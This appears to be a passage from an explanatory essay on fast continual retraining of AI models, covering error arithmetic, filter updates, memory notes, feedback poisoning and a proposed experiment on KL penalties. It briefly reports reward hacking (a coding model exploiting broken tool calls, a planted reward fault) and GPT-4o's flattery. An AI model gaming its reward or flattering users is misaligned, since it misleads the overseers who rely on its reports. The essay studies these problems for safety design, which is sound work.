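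Suppose a model handles a million tasks a day and makes a known mistake on one in a thousand. If the next version comes in 90 days, users encounter the mistake 90,000 times. If it comes in five hours, they encounter it about 200 times. Suppose also that a bad update spoils 1% of tasks for three days before the company withdraws it, which is 30,000 tasks. Fast retraining then reduces the total number of errors as long as it causes fewer than about three such updates for every mistake of this size it fixes. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally serious, so it suits a coding assistant better than a chatbot that people consult about their health.

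Freezing a system can also be unsafe. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt from an attacker who adapts. Defenders therefore have to keep updating, although they can often update a filter around the model without changing the model's weights.

Companies have other ways to correct a frozen model. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by changing its instructions. A system can also keep notes from earlier work to look up later, and *When Memories Get Good* predicts that such notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Notes are easier to undo than training, because an operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights.

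Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated on every user's reaction, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Cursor combines reactions from a very large number of sessions before each update, which makes it harder for one person to influence the model. Combining reactions doesn't help when most users reward the same wrong thing, as with GPT-4o.

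### An experiment on useful learning

To test whether limits slow useful learning, a company could start with one model and randomly assign its users to four groups. The first group's model would stay frozen. The second group's model would retrain every few hours, with no limit on how much it could change. The third group's model would retrain just as often but with a KL penalty, and the fourth group's model would have no penalty but would update only once a month. Each model that retrains would learn only from its own group, and all four would have to pass the same safety checks before any release.

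The company would then need measures of quality that are never used in the reward. For a coding model, it could check whether the code still works after a month, and ask programmers to compare results without knowing which model produced them. It should test old skills and refusals on a fixed set of requests, and add a new set each time so that a model can't do well by improving only on the fixed one.

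If the penalty reduces growth in both reward and independently measured quality, it is slowing useful learning. If it reduces only the growth in reward, it is mostly blocking tricks such as Composer's broken calls. Testing several values of β would show where the penalty goes from mostly blocking tricks to slowing useful learning. Comparing the second group with the fourth would show how much the frequent updates contribute.

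Every comparison should use the originally deployed model as its baseline. *ContinualDrive* found that a common measure of forgetting showed no detectable change in planners that had become worse than the deployed one. This measure compares a system's final performance on a task with its performance just after it learned that task. Suppose a planner scores 80 when deployed, 75 just after an update and 75 at the end. The measure gives zero, although the update lowered the score by five points.

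The results would be easier to interpret if the company planted two problems in a test with paid volunteers. First, it could put a fault into the reward, such as ignoring invalid tool calls, and count the updates before each model exploits it and before monitoring catches it. Second, it could change a software library that the volunteers use and record how long each model keeps writing code for the old version. A good limit would delay learning to exploit the fault much more than learning to use the new version.
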